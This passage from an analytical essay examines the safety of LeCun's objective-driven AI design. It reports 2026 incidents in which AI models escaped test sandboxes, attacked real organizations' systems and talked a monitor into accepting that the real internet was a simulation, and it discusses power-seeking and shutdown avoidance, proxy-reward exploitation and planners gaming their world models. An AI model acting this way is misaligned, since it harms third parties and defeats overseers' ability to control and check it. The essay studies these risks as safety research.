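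LeCun's objection is stronger if the system is supposed to act. According to the notes in *Panel Discussion*, Bengio answered that one can build agents on top of a goal-free predictor by using it to predict which action leads to a desired outcome. He said he was concerned about hidden agency, in which an AI has learned goals that nobody specified, and didn't object to agency itself. He also mentioned choosing actions for how much they would reveal about the world, as scientists do when they design experiments.

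On this account, the two men's views are closer than their slogans suggest. A predictor that someone queries for the best action looks a lot like LeCun's world model with a planner attached. Both want the goal to be explicit and separate from the part of the system that predicts.

But LeCun relies mainly on the guardrails, while Bengio first wants assurance about the predictor. At the workshop, Bengio warned that if a world model makes only single-valued predictions, an optimizer will find plans that look good because the model is wrong about them. He proposed a model that represents its own uncertainty, so that the agent can act cautiously in unfamiliar situations. INTACT's wide search apparently had this problem even in small simulated tasks. LeCun himself listed "preventing bad plans in uncertain parts of the space" as an open problem in 2023.

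### The 2026 security-test incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, then searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during security tests. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. According to the test instructions, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected.

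LeCun blamed the people who ran the tests. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He called the sandboxes "leaky and horribly designed" and the incidents "totally preventable". The only incident the article names is OpenAI's.

Anthropic at first took a similar view of its own cases, describing them as closer to operational failures. In September it withdrew that judgment in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which found two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task.

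The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, whose written reasoning repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic's researchers reran the model from points in the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

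LeCun is right about prevention. Anthropic also believes that proper isolation would have stopped its four incidents. None of the test instructions specified which systems were off limits. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) adds that the models in both companies' incidents seem to have pursued their assigned tasks rather than goals of their own.

But poor containment can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so there was no leak. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the other 34 it didn't, so access alone did not determine what the model did.

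LeCun could have used these findings to support his second premise, since the models' restraint depended heavily on how they interpreted a situation. Further training seems to have reduced the problem without solving it. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about applying these figures to the real world. It also found that the classifiers it ships with Claude Fable 5, a publicly released model, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The testers had deliberately switched off such safeguards. LLM agents can evidently have guardrails too, even if these are outside the model.

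LeCun's plan to make AI safe by trial and error depends on reliable sandboxes. If leading AI companies can't build them, as his own diagnosis suggests, security has to improve before the planners do.

The incidents don't test objective-driven AI, because none of the reports describes an agent that chose its actions by minimizing an explicit cost with guardrails on predicted states. No planner of the kind LeCun favors has faced a comparable test either. V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot-arm planner, has no guardrail costs.

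A planner with a guardrail against entering other people's systems might have rejected these plans at once, but only if it had correctly predicted that the systems belonged to someone else. If its world model had represented them as part of a simulation, the guardrail would have added no cost. One of Anthropic's monitors, an AI system that checks other models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, made a similar mistake. When Anthropic tried it on the Mythos 5 incident, it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated and raised no alarm.

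## Whether the costs and guardrails would hold

Even with perfect predictions, a planner can act unsafely if the costs it minimizes are poorly chosen. LeCun gives examples of what the intrinsic cost might contain, but no formula. For a robot, "pain" and "hunger" would stand for measurements such as external force overloads and a low battery, and "instinctive fears" would keep it away from extreme heat or dangerous chemicals. Curiosity would help it learn by rewarding new situations. The social terms would lower the cost when people praise the robot or when it perceives joy in them, and raise the cost when people are in pain.

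LeCun prefers giving an agent objectives to programming its behaviors, because a fixed routine can fail in unexpected conditions, while an agent with an objective can look for another way to achieve it. His critics worry that some of those other ways could be harmful.

### Drives that give reasons to seek power

Steven Byrnes argued in 2023 that several of these drives work against human control. An agent that minimizes hunger has a reason to make sure nobody can refuse to recharge it. An agent that avoids pain has a reason to gain power over anyone who might hurt it, and a curious agent has a reason to escape owners who give it nothing new to do. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different goals benefit from the same means, such as resources and staying switched on.

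Byrnes doubts that deleting these three drives would solve the problem. Curiosity may be essential for learning, and even a goal like designing a better solar cell gives an agent a reason to acquire resources. He also doubts that treating the agent well would be enough, since kindness doesn't make a sociopath kind in return. The agent would have to value kindness for its own sake.

The social terms are supposed to provide that, but LeCun describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how engineers would build them. In his version, people rate frames of the robot's video from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether nearby humans are experiencing joy. A network, which Byrnes calls the Prosociality Score Model, learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings. The engineers then freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost.

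An agent could earn an excellent score by strapping people into beds and keeping them on a heroin drip, as long as they kept thanking it. It might also find that films of happy people score even higher with odd textures added. Byrnes doesn't say an agent would necessarily do either. But a network trained on ordinary scenes can be badly wrong about strange ones, and a planner searches for whatever scores best, even if the high score is the network's mistake. The critic can go wrong in the same way, because it has to estimate the cost of situations unlike any in the agent's memory.

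Byrnes thinks a solution is possible in principle, since something in human brains produces kindness. He considers how to write code that does the same an open problem, and would stop other work on the design until someone has solved it.

### The 2019 debate

LeCun had answered the argument about power-seeking before he published his design. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that the impulse to dominate comes from a survival instinct produced by evolution, and that AI never needed to evolve such an instinct. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, replied on Facebook with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange.

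To put numbers on Russell's example, suppose that failing to bring the coffee has a cost of 10, and that there is a 1% chance of a person switching the robot off on the way. Leaving the person alone then has an expected cost of 0.1. If disabling the person adds no cost, that plan has an expected cost of 0, so the robot chooses it even without a survival instinct.

LeCun replied that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out a safeguard. He is right that a simple term is enough in this example, because any cost above 0.1 for disabling a person changes the robot's choice. But the robot could then lock the person out of the room, which this term doesn't cover. Richard Mallah, another participant, objected that there are too many such caveats to add each one to an objective. This objection also applies to LeCun's later plan for many simple guardrails.

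LeCun relied more on correcting objectives after bad effects appear. He agreed that designers can't predict every consequence of an objective, so they must be able to update it. He pointed out that Facebook, where he worked, had stopped maximizing clicks. Russell took this as support for his own view, because Facebook had given a powerful system the wrong objective in the first place. The episode supports both of them. Facebook did correct the objective, but its software had no way to plan against the correction. Bengio added that mistakes by more powerful agents would do more damage and leave less time to react.

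The 2022 design makes it harder to see how people would correct the agent. In 2019, LeCun expected people to modify an AI's intrinsic objective directly, and he said that autonomous systems would need a trainable part in their objective. By 2022, he wanted neither learning nor "external modifications" to change the intrinsic cost. The two positions are compatible if only the manufacturer can replace the cost, or if people correct the agent through its trainable critic. But an agent that plans under the old cost may have a reason to prevent the replacement, much as the coffee robot has a reason to stay switched on.

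LeCun also argued that subgoals are much weaker drives than hard-wired objectives, citing the lack of domination among orangutans. That may be true of animals, but a Mode-2 planner adds up predicted costs, so the weight of a subgoal depends on how much achieving it lowers the total.

Russell's robot example shows that a harmless goal can lead to power-seeking, but not how often it would. Thorstad argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that the leading attempts to prove a more general result face five challenges. Alex Turner often agreed with Russell and Bengio, but wrote in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence between LeCun* that he found the 2019 debate confused.

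### Leventov's changes to the design

In *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, Roman Leventov (2023) tried to repair the design by proposing an "Altruism Controller" that records how much the social and self-interested cost terms usually contribute to each kind of plan. For example, saving power normally decides how a robot opens a kitchen cabinet, but people's happiness should weigh more in its plan for the day. If self-interest weighed unusually heavily in a plan for the day, the controller would make the agent reconsider at a higher level or have the configurator adjust the actor.

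Leventov also wanted extra critics to judge whether plans meet human standards in fields such as ethics and science. He conceded that people disagree about those standards, that the controller could fail, and that the robot might tamper with it. Byrnes replied that he would not know what code to write for such critics even if only one person's opinions mattered. The controller is the more concrete proposal, but it depends on social terms that already measure the right thing. If the agent scores sedated, grateful people as happy, the controller will rate a plan that leaves people in that state as very altruistic.

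### Planners that exploit their world models

LeCun wrote in a February 2026 post, reproduced in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), that an objective-driven system must obey its guardrails "by construction". The system's design can ensure that the planner applies the guardrails to its predictions, but those predictions may be wrong.

Suppose that plan X has a task cost of 10 and violates no guardrail. Plan Y has a task cost of 4 but a violation of 1, which the planner multiplies by a weight w. Y's total is 4 + w, so the planner chooses Y whenever w is below 6. A large weight seems to settle the matter, unless the world model underestimates the violation:

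| Weight w | Predicted violation of Y | Total for X | Total for Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 4 + 5 = 9 | Y |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 4 + 100 = 104 | X |
| 100 | 0.05 | 10 | 4 + 5 = 9 | Y |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 10 | 4 + 50 = 54 | X |

In general, the planner chooses Y if its predicted violation is below 6/w. Raising the weight w narrows that range, but no weight helps if the model predicts no violation. The weight may not be safe either, because in LeCun's 2022 design the configurator sets the weights of the intrinsic cost terms and could lower w below 6 without changing the immutable term.

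A hard constraint would reject every plan with a predicted violation above zero, so it would reject Y at 0.05 as well as at 1, and the configurator couldn't trade the constraint off against the task. The constraint would still accept Y at a predicted violation of 0. It could also be too strict. If the model wrongly predicted a violation of 0.01 for X, the constraint would leave the agent with no plan, while a weight of 100 would raise X's total only to 11.

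As Bengio warned, a planner tends to find plans that score well only because the model is wrong about them, and a longer search can find more of them. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured this by running the best plan after each round of a search. In one test, DINO-WM, the planner with a frozen image encoder, had to steer an agent through a door between two rooms. Its success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling.

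In seven of the thirteen tested combinations of world model, task and search method, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. Keeping every action within the range of the training data helped only partly, because actions within that range can still form a sequence that the model mispredicts.

Tian and colleagues' remedy checks whether a plan's actions match its predicted states. A small network takes two consecutive predicted states and estimates the sum of the actions between them. If the estimate differs from the sum in the plan, the planner adds a penalty. This raised success in the door task from 39% to 76% without retraining the world model. The check also helped when the planner replanned as it went, raising success from 70% to 81% in a task where a robot arm moves a cube.

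The choice of training data can matter even more. Kapitonova and Ball (2026), in *Neuro-Inspired Inverse Learning for Planning and Control*, trained a network to play a game like Pac-Man, in which a simulated four-legged robot collects pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. The network learned to make plans for which a frozen world model predicted higher reward. When the world model was trained only on sensible play, it predicted 37.98 pellets, but the robot collected 4.48. The plan with the highest predicted reward earned nothing. A world model trained on random moves made much more accurate predictions, and the robot then played better than chance at every difficulty level.

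A world model trained only on careful behavior may not predict the results of careless behavior, and engineers can't safely let a robot act at random around people to collect the missing data. Simulators can supply some of it if they simulate dangerous situations accurately.

Other remedies make the planner more cautious. Evers (2026), in *EfficientTDMPC*, a master's thesis on model-predictive control, used several world models and lowered a plan's score when their estimates disagreed:

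J = Q̂ − β · σ̂,

where Q̂ is the average predicted reward, σ̂ measures the disagreement and β sets the strength of the penalty. Evers applied the penalty to the plans from which the policy learns. A moderate penalty helped a simulated humanoid learn to walk, but larger ones made a simulated dog run worse. Using several models and averaging over different planning depths brought no clear gain when Evers tested each separately, though the full system outperformed its predecessor. Disagreement is also an imperfect warning, because models trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

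Evers defends letting the planner exploit errors while it acts, because the resulting failures provide data for correcting those errors. That is reasonable in a simulator, but with a guardrail, the agent would discover the error by causing the harm the guardrail was meant to prevent.

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes a related remedy, which adds the planner's own trajectories to the model's training data. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) instead restricts the search to learned skills, which translate into realistic sequences of actions.

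The best theoretical reply to worries about exploitation comes from *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026). For a one-step plan it proves that

expected loss from planning ≤ 2c₀ · maxₐ √R(a),

where R(a) is the model's error for action a and c₀ is a constant. A sufficiently accurate model therefore guarantees a nearly optimal plan. But the bound uses the action with the largest error, so a low average error isn't enough, and for a plan of T steps the bound is roughly T times as large. LeCun's guarantee thus needs a model that is accurate even for actions the agent should never take.

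### Reading the plans

If a guardrail misses a bad plan, a person might still notice it. In *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* (2022), Ivan Vendrov argued that LeCun's agents would be much easier to understand than agents without explicit plans, because each action could be clearly explained by the agent's prediction that it would lead to a certain low-cost state. Overseers who could decode the predicted states could look for catastrophic ones before the agent acted. Vendrov conceded that a sufficiently powerful agent could learn to get around such checks, but thought the design gave overseers a big advantage.

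Decoding works at least in simple cases. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied H-JEPA, the layered planner described earlier, as it guided a simulated robot through a maze. The researchers recovered maze coordinates from its abstract subgoals almost perfectly. In failed runs, 2.34% of the subgoals were inside walls, compared with 0.89% in successful ones. An overseer could have flagged those subgoals as impossible. Telling from a list of numbers whether a plan deceives someone would be much harder, and nobody has shown that it can be done with a JEPA.

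Even a readable plan shows only what the agent predicts. Tian and colleagues found that failed plans looked normal in the model's predictions, and that no score they computed from those predictions reliably separated failed plans from successful ones. Inspecting plans is therefore better at revealing harm the agent predicts than harm it would cause by mistake.

Vendrov was unsure whether the modules would stay separate in training. The world model or the configurator might learn policies of its own, and the visible plan would then no longer explain the agent's behavior. LeCun's design makes this possible because gradients of the cost can pass through the world model for learning as well as for planning. If training used these gradients to change the world model, it could lower the cost by making the predictions more favorable. Training the world model only to predict observations would remove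 that incentive. One commenter on Vendrov's post was moderately optimistic that a world model could remain just a world model if engineers tailored it narrowly to prediction. The configurator is harder to isolate because its purpose is to adjust the other modules.

### Guardrails in Mode-1

All of these safeguards assume that the agent plans. A Mode-1 policy acts without using the cost, so a guardrail constrains a reactive agent only as far as the policy has learned it. This follows from the design, though LeCun doesn't draw the conclusion in his description of Mode-1. In the four-position example, an agent whose policy was trained before anyone stood at position 1 would walk into the person there, however high the guardrail cost was.

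In the 2019 debate, LeCun presented a similar property as reassuring. He said that existing systems train in advance and then act "with no regards to the objective", so they can't spontaneously deviate from their original behavior. This also means they can't change their behavior when a guardrail requires it.

A policy trained to copy safe plans would act safely in familiar situations, but it would also copy the planner's mistakes. For example, Kapitonova and Ball's game-playing network produces a whole plan in one pass, so its exaggerated expectations came entirely from training against a faulty model. Relying on such policies is still tempting in practice, because a policy like INTACT's can outperform a full search.

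The obvious safeguard is to let the policy propose an action, have the world model predict the result, and apply the guardrails before the agent moves. This takes far less computation than planning, because the model evaluates only one proposal instead of thousands. The agent would no longer strictly be in Mode-1, though it wouldn't be searching for the best plan either.

Experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that a world model is better at judging a policy's proposed plans than at guiding a long search. The researchers reset a simulated robot to the same state before carrying out each of eight candidate plans. When the plans came from a policy trained on recorded behavior, the model's ranking had a correlation of 0.28 with the actual results. When they came from a long gradient search against the model, the correlation was −0.03, no better than chance. The model also underestimated the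 final error by an average of 1.2 for the policy's plans and 17.4 for the search's plans.

That second result matters more for guardrails. If the model underestimates every violation by the same amount, it still ranks actions correctly, but it can wrongly judge a single action to be safe. The experiments measured distance from a goal, so they don't show how well a model would predict harm. They also used a policy that had learned from real recordings. A policy trained to copy a planner may have learned the errors of the model that is supposed to check it. In that case, a second model trained on different data would be a better check.

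The agent also needs something to do when the check rejects an action. It could switch to Mode-2 and plan, but a planner as slow as V-JEPA 2-AC would be no use to a car in traffic. The car's designers would have to choose a default such as braking, which is usually safe but can cause a crash on a busy motorway.
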